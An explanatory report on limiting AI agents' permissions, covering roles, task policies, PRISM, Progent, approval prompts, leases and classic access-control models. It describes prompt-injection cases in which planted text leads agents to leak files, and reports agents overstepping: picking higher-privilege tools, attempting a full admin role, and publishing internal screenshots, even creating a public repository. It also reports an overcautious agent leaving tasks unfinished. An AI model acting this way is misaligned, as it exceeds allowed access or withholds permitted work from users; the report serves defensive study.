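MiniScope might not stop the email with Lopes's file. If the employee had approved sending email for the session, the scope would cover a message to any address. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the arguments or switch to another operation within an approved scope. They suggest that MiniScope could read the recipient from the plan and limit permission to that person, but they worry that users would tire of such detailed requests and approve them without reading them.

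### The role as a ceiling

Several proposals keep the role and add narrower rules beneath it. The role sets the most an agent may ever do, and the task policy selects part of that:

allowed calls = A(role) ∩ A(task)

In Del Rosario and colleagues' version, a planning model assigns each step an agent, a role and a short list of tools. If a step lists an email tool for an agent in the DataReader role, the software blocks the agent when it tries to use the tool, because the role excludes communication. They describe this as an extension of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents in which a task's tool list already overrides the agent's own.

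*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) adds a third layer, which prohibits certain combinations of permissions. The ceiling on an agent's permissions is looked up by department, so an engineering agent has the same ceiling whether it is summarising a short text file or repairing a live system. A classifier therefore has to work out which permissions each task needs. Noyan wrote a company policy and 600 sample tasks to test such classifiers, and revised the two together until the number of ceiling violations fell from 46 to 3. The violations were presumably tasks that needed more than their department's ceiling allowed. Noyan notes that this reduction does not show how well the architecture performs.

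*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can calculate new permissions each time. The paper tests role, policy and task rules together and concludes that calculating permissions for each task is feasible.

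The ceiling works only if nothing that happens during the task can raise it, which *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes a formal requirement. An agent can earn more authority below the ceiling by performing well, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself, because the agent may be able to manufacture evidence of good behaviour. A person's approval of one action need not override the other checks. In *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), an approved action must still come from the agent currently assigned to the task and fall within the task's scope.

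Progent can combine a fixed policy, which Shi and colleagues call generic, with a policy for each task. It checks the generic policy first and applies the task policy only to calls that no generic rule matches. Suppose the company writes the viewer role as four generic rules, each allowing one of the viewer's tools. A task policy could then allow send_email, because no generic rule covers it, but could not further restrict the viewer's four tools. By Shi and colleagues' own definitions, this example contradicts their claim that the combined policy allows only calls that the generic policy allows. The company should instead write the viewer role as generic rules that forbid the other eight tools, because a task policy cannot restore a call that a generic rule forbids.

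### Shells, browsers and screens

Argument rules work well when each argument has a clear meaning. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has four tools. Three read, write and edit files, and each takes a file path, which a rule can compare with a permitted folder. The fourth, bash, takes a command as a single piece of text and can start almost any program. A rule about that argument can match only the command's text, the same weakness that Claude Code's rules against particular commands have.

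The workspace's run_script has this problem because its argument is a whole program. If the agent uses scripts mainly to add up spreadsheet columns, the company could replace run_script with a tool that takes a file and a column name. It could then write useful rules for both arguments, but the agent could no longer do anything the company hadn't anticipated. If that is too restrictive, the company can run scripts in a sandbox, which limits their effects whatever code they contain.

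Browsers have a similar mismatch. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. No simple rule about clicks and keystrokes can express that limit. The policy also has to change with the task. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. But by then it may have read text from strangers, so it is risky to let the same model choose the new policy.

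Progent cannot yet handle tools that work through a graphical interface. Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version could confine clicks to one region of the screen, such as a single application's window. This would keep the agent out of other applications, but it would not distinguish a "save" button from a "delete" button inside the permitted one. When a user runs Progent as a separate proxy, without changing the agent's code, it checks only the calls that pass through the proxy, so it misses some tools that are built into the agent.

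### The right recipient and the wrong content

Suppose the agent writes to Lopes's real address but attaches another customer's file. The role, the tool and the recipient are all correct. A rule could list the files that may go to Lopes, but Progent's conditions can use only constants and the values in the call. They can't look up who owns a file, so someone has to prepare the list in advance. Limiting search_files to Lopes's records would be simpler, because the agent then couldn't find the other file through a search.

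Neither rule controls what the agent writes in the message. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a report from a website and emails the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker has altered the report, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still send the chief executive a deceptive message. Rules that track where information came from can catch some of these cases. For the rest, the company has to check the content, for example by having a person read messages before the agent sends them.

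### Rules that a model gets wrong

A person cannot write new argument rules for every task, so systems such as Progent have a language model write most of them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling the model to be stricter may therefore reduce excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of the necessary ones.

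Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models choose permissions when the correct answer can be calculated. They gave the models the full plan and the operations that each scope covers, and asked for the smallest sufficient permissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models matched it for 20% to 34%. The three stronger models usually granted enough access, and their most common mistake was granting too much.

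A model can also write different rules for the same task. When Sharma and colleagues gave Progent identical requests a second time, its decisions matched the first run on 92.5% of calls. The second run allowed 106 calls that the first had correctly refused, and refused 38 legitimate calls that the first had allowed. An administrator who tests one policy therefore can't be sure that the next one generated for the same request will be as good.

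Mistaken refusals add up over a long task. If a policy allows each needed call with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, the chance that a task with ten calls meets no mistaken refusal is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

An agent can sometimes recover by trying another permitted call, so not all of the remaining 18% of tasks would fail.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policies error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them. It also warns that planted text could cause Progent's updates to relax a policy. The solver would identify such a change as an expansion, but the change would still take effect if the user had chosen to approve all expansions automatically.

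### Why keep the role

Roles avoid several of these problems because they are simple. A manager can read the workspace's whole table of roles in a minute and object to any line. Nobody could review the argument rules for thousands of tasks this way, especially if a model writes new ones each time. Del Rosario and colleagues add that a company can reuse a role across many agents and record each action under the role that permitted it. An auditor can then compare the log with a short list of permissions that stayed the same all month.

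A role also limits the damage when a finer rule is wrong. If a model writes a policy that allows refunds for a task that only needs a ticket summary, an agent with the viewer role still cannot issue one, because the role does not permit issue_refund. This holds however persuasive the planted text was and whoever approved the expanded permissions. The limit is stronger if the agent never receives the payment credential, because a mistake in the rules then cannot let the agent use it.

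This protection covers only the tools that the role excludes. The editor role includes send_email, so only the recipient rule stops Lopes's file from going to the other address. If a model had written that rule to allow any recipient, the role would not have stopped the email. An agent that answers tickets only by commenting on them could have a role without send_email, which would block the email even if the recipient rule were wrong.

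## How many roles to have and what finer ones cost

A role can withhold a tool only if no task that uses the role needs it. To withhold more tools, a company must divide its tasks among more roles, and someone has to write, review and assign each one.

### Choosing roles for three tasks

Suppose the workspace's agent does three kinds of task. It answers tickets with read_ticket and comment, writes guides with search_files and create_doc, and pays refunds with read_ticket and issue_refund. The excess of a role r for a task T is the number of tools in the role that the task doesn't need:

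excess(r, T) = |perms(r) \ needed(T)|

| Roles | Answering | Writing | Refunding | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answering and refunding share a role | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Answering and writing share a role | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Three roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the pairing that leaves fewer unneeded tools, a second role removes over three-quarters of the excess, so a third can remove little more. But that pairing also lets every agent that answers tickets pay refunds. The other pairing leaves twice as many unneeded tools, though none of them can move money. If issue_refund counts as w tools and every other tool counts as one, the total excess is w + 1 for the first pairing and 4 for the second. The second is therefore better if the company considers an unneeded refund tool more than three times as bad as any other unneeded tool.

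Even a single task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, had more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. These sets always allowed different operations. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't settle which set to choose, because Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and another that reaches 11.

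### Role explosion

Roles can multiply until nobody can keep track of them, a problem administrators call role explosion. It often happens because each role combines several attributes. A company with five kinds of task, four departments and three regions could end up with 60 roles, and a fourth region would add 20 more. The workspace's table of three roles and 12 tools has 36 entries to review, but a table of 60 roles for the same tools would have 720.

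Narrow roles also fit mixed tasks badly. If a ticket needs both an answer and a refund, neither the answering role nor the refunding role is enough. The company can create a fourth role or let the agent use both roles, but either way the agent gets the same three tools as in the shared role that the company had split up.

Limiting the data that a tool returns can keep the number of roles from growing as much, because one store manager role can then serve every store. This approach is harder to use when tasks need different tools.

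### Mining roles from past use

Role mining derives roles from existing records. It starts with a table of the permissions each user has or has used. An algorithm then assigns users to roles (UA) and permissions to roles (PA) so that each user's roles together give the permissions in the table. The usual aim is to use as few roles as possible. If 20 clerks use read_ticket and comment, and five of them also use issue_refund, two roles are enough to describe all 20.

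A new agent has no such record. The company could give it broad access, watch what it uses and narrow the role later, but Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better and rarely do. The site's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option.

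### How much permission people leave unused

The company could instead copy the permissions of the employees who used to do the work, but employees usually have far more permissions than they use. Cyera, a data security company, and Oso, which sells authorisation software, studied 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million users over 90 days. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), so many permissions went unused mainly because in most applications only four in 100 workers did anything. Those four used 17% of their permissions.

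If all workers had similar numbers of permissions, these two figures would put total use below 1%. The 96% therefore seems to reflect idle accounts more than excess permissions within a job. An agent that a company sets up to work in an application is more like the active workers, so the 83% they left unused is probably the better guide.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) counts a permission as used if someone exercises it once. A salesperson who can read 500 sales records and opens one has fully used that permission, so the study's main figure doesn't capture excess access to individual records. An older analysis cited by Parkinson and colleagues found that identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. The Oso study, done with Cyera, is mainly about people rather than agents, and both companies sell products for reducing excess access.

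An unused permission may still be necessary. A clerk who closes the accounts once a year needs a permission that might not appear in 90 days of records. Conversely, an agent may often use a tool that it could do without.

### How PRISM derives roles by experiment

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) uses experiments instead of records of past use. A company can run an agent in a sandbox, take away a tool, and see whether the agent still succeeds, whereas it can't easily make an employee repeat a task with different permissions.

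PRISM first runs each task with every tool available. It then resets the sandbox, removes some of the tools and runs the task again. Let S be the other tools available. A tool's necessity is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

necessity(t | T, S) = Pr[success with S and t] − Pr[success with S but not t]

In one example, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time with all its tools, 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and 8% without the tool for creating bug reports. Removing the terminal made no clear difference, and the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. The agent used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of ordinary runs, so a method that selects tools by how often the agent uses them would have kept it.

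The set S matters because tools can replace one another. If an agent can answer a customer with either comment or send_email, removing either one has no effect, but removing both makes the task impossible. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the experiment to check the instruction files that coding agents read. It removes one requested permission at a time and flags the file as suspicious if the agent's work still passes its tests. This could catch a file that an attacker has altered to request too much, but if the task needs either of two permissions, it could flag both.

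PRISM can't test every combination of tools, since 47 tools have about 140 trillion subsets. It therefore trains a model to predict whether a task will succeed with a given set. Luo and colleagues allowed 512 sandbox runs per benchmark, which PRISM uses mainly on sets where the prediction is uncertain, high-risk tools are present and few tools remain.

PRISM next groups tasks into roles so that the tasks in each group can succeed with the same small set of tools, and it penalises high-risk tools more heavily than others. To choose the number of roles, it plots the predicted failure rate against how finely the tasks are divided. With too few roles, dissimilar tasks must share one, so either some tasks fail or the roles need more tools. PRISM chooses the point where the curve bends most sharply, because adding roles after that reduces failures only slightly. In the three-task example, average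 excess is 3 with one role, 0.67 with two and 0 with three, so a similar rule would choose two roles.

PRISM then refines each role to limit what an attacker could do with it, and gives the administrator several alternatives. For the bug-report role, one alternative let the agent comment on existing reports instead of creating new ones. The administrator chose the version that suited the team.

PRISM trains a router that assigns a role from the task description alone, because the agent needs a role before it starts. When the router has low confidence, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user must approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

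### Blast radius

To compare roles, PRISM uses blast radius, the share of high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from one compromised tool. Let H be the set of all high-risk tools, m the tools in the role and e the tool where the attack enters. Then

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

PRISM computes Reach(e, m) from a graph of the tools. The graph has an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns the type of data the second requires, or if text from the first tool's output repeatedly appeared in the second's input during the full-access runs. PRISM then uses the entry tool that gives the highest result.

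In two of PRISM's three benchmarks, a tool counts as high-risk if it writes, sends data out or runs programs. By that standard, nine of the workspace's 12 tools are high-risk, all except read_ticket, search_files and list_members. If text in a ticket can lead to a call to any tool in the role, the blast radius is 9/9 for an editor, 2/9 for the role that answers and refunds, and 1/9 for the role that only answers. A role that only pays refunds also scores 1/9, because the measure gives a comment and a payment equal weight.

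Luo and colleagues compared the graph with the tools an attacker could actually reach from 200 random combinations of role and entry tool. The graph included 93.8% of the tools reached, plus an average of 0.7 tools the attacker could not reach. The cases it missed all involved credentials the agent passed on in ordinary language.

### What PRISM's tests found

The three benchmarks contain 325 tasks and 160 tools. In the table, RoleMiner is a standard role-mining method, and GNRM is a variant that tolerates errors in the records. Both learned from runs with full access. The role counts are averages over five repetitions.

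| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| GNRM | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| Progent | no roles | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

Having more roles did not make each role narrower. RoleMiner produced nearly three times as many roles as PRISM, and each contained over twice as many tools. RoleMiner kept high-risk tools that agents called often and dropped necessary tools that they called rarely. When Luo and colleagues replaced PRISM's grouping method with ordinary clustering of tasks, the number of roles rose to 13.1 and the blast radius to 22.8%.

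The choice of tools mattered as much as the number of roles. Without the step that accounts for an attacker, PRISM still produced 6.7 roles and completed 77.8% of tasks, but its blast radius was 27.3%.

The comparison with Progent, which checks the arguments of each call, is less informative. Luo and colleagues wrote a fixed policy for each class of task, so they didn't test Progent's policy updates. Blast radius also doesn't reflect limits on arguments, which are Progent's main advantage.

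Across 486 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the failures with PRISM were in tasks that needed write access. Finer roles can't prevent these failures, because the attacker is misusing a tool that the task requires.

The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all far behind current models. A newer model might find a way to work without a tool that GPT-4o needed, so the company would have to repeat the experiments when it changed models. The environments were also simulated, and simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real tools do, so an agent might appear not to need a tool that it would need in an unusual case.

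PRISM's predictions are also less accurate when few tools remain, which is when it relies on them most. They were right 88.7% of the time with one or two tools removed, but only 81.4% with 20% to 40% of the tools left, and PRISM's final roles contain about 22% of the tools. The method also assumes future tasks will resemble those it tested, so a company would need to add new kinds of task as they appear.

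### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

If a role contains both a narrow tool and a powerful one for the same job, the agent decides which to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks.

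To see how agents react to setbacks, the benchmark makes standard tools fail at first with a temporary error. It measures how often a model uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones. Six of the 11 models did this in over 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures caused most of GPT-5.2's cases. It chose a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one standard tool and in another 35 after trying two.

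Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of unnecessary privileges. After such training, a small Qwen model's harm score on another benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessary privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege use worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities.

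*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that still found substantial over-privilege among ten later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Agents can also choose too broad a role. *FORTIS* (2026) has agents first choose a skill (a packaged capability) and then a tool. The models it tested often took more privilege than they needed at both stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it. A company that writes narrow roles should therefore not let the agent choose freely among them.

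### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

An agent might choose tools better if it knew which ones were powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran ToolPrivBench on eight models and labelled each tool with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs, they told the models to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools before moving to stronger ones.

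The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the difference. "Premature use" means using a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

| What the model received | Premature use | Any high-privilege use | Completed with standard tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

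Labels alone halved premature use, but mostly because the model tried each standard tool once before using a powerful one. A second try would have worked, since in this version the benchmark's standard tools fail only on the first call. The usual measure, which Yang and colleagues also used, doesn't count these delayed cases, so it understates how often agents use a stronger tool than they need.

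The label's content mattered, since labels showing each tool's typical response time did not reduce premature use in any model and increased it in some. In the two models tested with partly wrong labels, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers, so a model may also follow a wrong label.

Caution also left tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool prematurely, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks when it had neither the labels nor the instruction. It usually tried each standard tool once and then reported the failure to the user. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%, presumably because it told the model to retry.

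With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B still used a high-privilege tool in over a third of scenarios. An enforced role without those tools would have reduced that to zero. Labels are more useful when a role must include a powerful tool for some of its tasks.

### Approval prompts

Another way to keep a role small is to let the agent request more access when it needs it. This works only if the people who receive the requests read them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the company put the acceptance rate at 97%.

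A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, so Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the decline suggests that each extra prompt makes the others less useful.

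*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that repeated prompts can also lead people to grant broader permission than they intended. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A narrow role that causes constant prompts can therefore leave an agent with more access than a moderately broad role would.

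Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user checks actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it treated a vague request as permission. Auto mode may check actions better than a tired user does, but it can't guarantee that every harmful action will be blocked.

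People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections were probably disagreements about the work rather than security decisions. Still, the difference suggests that an agent should ask for approval once, when it proposes the task and the tools it needs, instead of before every tool call.

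### Leased and priced permissions

A company can also limit how long an agent keeps a permission, which would help with the common problem of access that outlasts an agent's work. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026).

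Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic least privilege combines time limits with prices. An agent starts with a small baseline set of permissions and can request others within limits its owner has set. A separate program grants each extra permission as a lease that expires automatically, with shorter leases for more powerful permissions. In the proposal's example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and up to 20 for writing.

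While the agent holds extra permissions, it spends a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ h·w, over all the extra permissions it holds

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h increases when the agent makes repeated requests, and s increases as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the company forbids. The agent can see these charges when it plans, and it can return a permission early to stop being charged for it.

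Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program in a public repository. It already reads public issues, which may contain planted instructions, so s starts at 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access raises s to 3 and the total to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then both reads and writes for six more and returns both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240.

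The proposal also works through an attack in which a planted instruction leads the agent to request read access to one private repository after another. The charge against the agent's budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, the budget can't cover a ninth repository, and it soon runs out. By then the agent has had access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to read them. A fixed ban on the forbidden combination, rather than the charge, stops it from publishing what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but not harm, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

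Nobody has tested the complete system, and the numbers in both examples are illustrative. The ToolPrivBench experiment with labels tested one part of the idea and found that most models respond to visible costs but often only postpone using the stronger tool. It did not include a budget that could run out. With such a budget, an attacker could block legitimate work by making the agent waste it.

Leases don't depend on prices, and companies can already use them. GitHub, for example, can issue an application a token that expires after an hour and works only on named repositories. In the workspace, the answering role could exclude issue_refund, and a manager could lease the tool to the agent for ten minutes whenever a customer was due a refund. With six refunds a day, the agent could pay out money for one hour instead of a full working day, and the company would not need another role. The agent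 could still misuse the tool if it read a ticket with planted instructions during a lease.

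## Permitted actions that do harm in combination

A permission check normally covers one call at a time. Suppose an employee asks the workspace's editor agent to tell a supplier about a faulty kettle. The agent opens the tickets that mention the fault and emails the supplier a summary that includes three customers' names and phone numbers. The editor role lets the agent read any ticket, and the supplier is an approved recipient, so the host allows every call. The company has a rule against giving customers' details to suppliers, but no check enforces it, because neither reading a ticket nor writing to a supplier breaks the rule on its own.

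In the notation of the role-based model, a sequence of calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ passes if

tool(cᵢ) ∈ perms(s) for every i

The test on each call gives the same result whatever the agent did before. A host that accepts both read_ticket and an email to the supplier must therefore accept one after the other. Argument rules have the same limit if they use only constants and the values in the call. To refuse the email only when the agent has read a ticket, the host needs a record of what the agent has read.

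An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li (2026) calls an agent a "hijacked authorized agent" if planted text leads it outside its task while its account still permits each action. Li studies scientific supercomputers, where researchers often belong to several projects. If a researcher asks an agent why a job failed in project A, an instruction planted in the job's log could lead the agent to read files from project B. Because the researcher belongs to both projects, the system's records would show only ordinary activity. Login systems verify who the user is and file permissions determine what the account may open, but neither records what task the user gave the agent. Monitoring outgoing data may not help either, because the agent's routine requests to its language model can contain the files. The paper analyses the threat but does not measure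 how often such attacks succeed.

### Counting the combinations

Three of the workspace's twelve tools return private data: read_ticket, search_files and list_members. Four can send data to outsiders: fetch_url (in the web address it requests), send_email, share_file and run_script. The editor has all twelve tools, which make 66 pairs. In 12 of those pairs (3 × 4), one tool returns private data and the other can send it to outsiders. The viewer has only fetch_url and the three tools that return private data, so three of its six pairs allow the same thing.

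These counts are somewhat low. They leave out `comment`, which normally reaches only the customer who opened the ticket. Including it would raise the editor's count to 15. The counts also don't include `run_script`'s ability to read a file and send it in a single call.

Other pairs do harm without disclosing anything. The refund program blocks refunds larger than the amount the customer spent. If the company keeps its sales records in a spreadsheet that editors can change, an agent can raise the recorded price with edit_doc and then refund the higher amount. The role permits both calls, and the refund passes the program's check.

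Twelve tools make 66 pairs, which an administrator could review in a day or two. An agent can get about 40 tools from GitHub's tool server. These make about 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so a person is unlikely to review them all.

### Screenshots that agents published

Permitted actions can do harm in combination even without an attacker or a careless instruction. In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. According to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), developers had asked coding agents to prove that a user interface change worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line. Some of them therefore put the screenshots in public repositories,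 where reviewers and anyone else could see them.

At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing unreleased features. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5. When the agent could not attach images from a private repository, it created a public one.

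The agents had permission to take screenshots, create repositories and upload files, each of which a developer might want. In 93% of cases, the leaked images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so a company would not have stopped those leaks by banning public repositories in its own GitHub organisation.

### Access control and information flow

Access control determines who may open a document. Information-flow control also covers where the document's contents go afterwards, including into copies and summaries. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control and encryption do not directly enforce information-flow policies, such as a requirement that an attacker be unable to infer secret inputs from a system's outputs.

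Agents rewrite what they read, and a file's access list does not cover the rewritten text. If an agent reads a salary spreadsheet and then mentions someone's salary in an email, the file service cannot control who reads that email.

Security researchers worked on forbidden combinations long before there were AI agents, first to prevent fraud and later to prevent leaks.

### Separation of duty

If one clerk can both register a supplier and pay it, the clerk can invent a supplier and keep the money. If the two steps need different clerks, the fraud takes a conspiracy. Role-based systems can enforce separation of duty by making roles mutually exclusive, the method examined by Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as a Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. The US standard for role-based access control, which Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based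 Access Control*, put forward, has a static and a dynamic form. In the simplest case, where X is a set of conflicting roles, the two forms are

static: no user may be assigned more than one role in X

dynamic: |roles(s) ∩ X| ≤ 1 for every session s

*Static/Dynamic Separation of Duties notion*, the documentation for RootAsRole, a tool that assigns administrative roles, describes two kinds of rule for separating duties. Under a static rule, a system administrator could not also be a network or backup administrator. Under a dynamic rule, one person could have all three roles but use only one in any session.

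Suppose the workspace had a Reader role with the three private tools and a Sender role with the four outward ones. A static rule would stop the agent from ever having both roles, so it could not answer tickets by email. A dynamic rule would let it switch between the roles but not use both at once. The ticket's text would stay in the agent's context after the switch, so the agent could still read it as a Reader and then send it as a Sender.

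Both forms also depend on which tools the administrator has assigned to each role. If the old editor role still exists and includes all twelve tools, a rule that makes Reader and Sender mutually exclusive does not restrict an agent with the editor role.

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, included separation of duty in a set of rules for keeping business data correct. They noted that most work on computer security concerned disclosure, while businesses cared more about integrity. Their model stores each permission as a triple of a user, a program and the data that the program may access for that user. People can change important data only through certified programs, and a security officer certifies that the triples separate conflicting duties.

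These rules would prevent the inflated refund. The workspace would have a triple for the program that records sales and none that lets the agent use edit_doc on the sales spreadsheet. The agent could still edit other documents. But the officer has to notice in advance that the refund limit depends on that spreadsheet. The rules also do little about the email to the supplier, because it leaves all the company's records correct.

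### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule in which permission depends on what someone has already read. Its example is an analyst at a financial firm that advises competing companies. The analyst can start with any company's files, but opening them blocks access to the files of that company's competitors. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open a bank's files, but not Oil Company B's.

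The system groups competitors into conflict classes and keeps a record of which files each person has opened. Let x be a file's conflict class and y the company it concerns. A person may open file r if, for every file c that they have already opened,

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

An analyst may open a file only if each file they opened earlier belongs to the same company or to a different line of business. No role can express this rule, because two analysts with the same role can have different permissions once they have opened different files.

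Brewer and Nash also restricted writing. Suppose one analyst may read Oil Company A's files and a bank's, and another may read Oil Company B's files and the same bank's. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. The system therefore blocks a person from writing to one company's files if that person can read confidential information about any other company.

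This second rule is so strict that an analyst who has opened files on both an oil company and a bank cannot write to either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observed that a person could get write access to only one object, and only early on. Instead of this rule, Kessler proposed adding more walls to prevent indirect leaks. Brewer and Nash had also argued that the standard military model of security labels could not represent their policy correctly. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disputed this by showing how a system of ordered labels could enforce the policy.

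In the workspace, each customer could count as a company, with all customers in one conflict class. After opening Lopes's ticket, the agent could not open another customer's, so it could not attach the wrong customer's file to Lopes's email. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class, which is expensive when the analysts are people. Agents are easier to separate, because the company running the agent can discard its context and start a new session for the next customer.

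### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow labels apply a similar idea to any kind of data. The host attaches labels to each item, such as the customer it concerns, and keeps the set L of all labels on anything the session has read. Each destination d has a set clear(d) of labels it may receive. The host allows a message only if

L ⊆ clear(d)

After the agent reads three tickets about the kettle, L contains three customers' labels. The supplier's clearance contains none of them, so the host blocks the email to the supplier. If the agent had read only Lopes's ticket, it could email Lopes.

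The rule would also block a harmless email that says only that the kettle overheats. In an ordinary program, software can often work out which inputs affect which outputs, using programming-language techniques like those Sabelfeld and Myers describe. No comparably reliable method exists for a language model's answer. The host has to assume that everything in the context may have influenced every sentence, so L only grows, and in a long session the agent can become unable to send anything to anyone.

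Someone has to remove labels deliberately to let the harmless email through. Brewer and Nash allowed for this with "sanitized" information, which can flow freely because the company it came from is disguised. They assumed that effective disguise was possible and noted that it takes enough data to keep readers from working out the source. A monthly count of faults by product probably has enough data, while a summary of three complaints may not.

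### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

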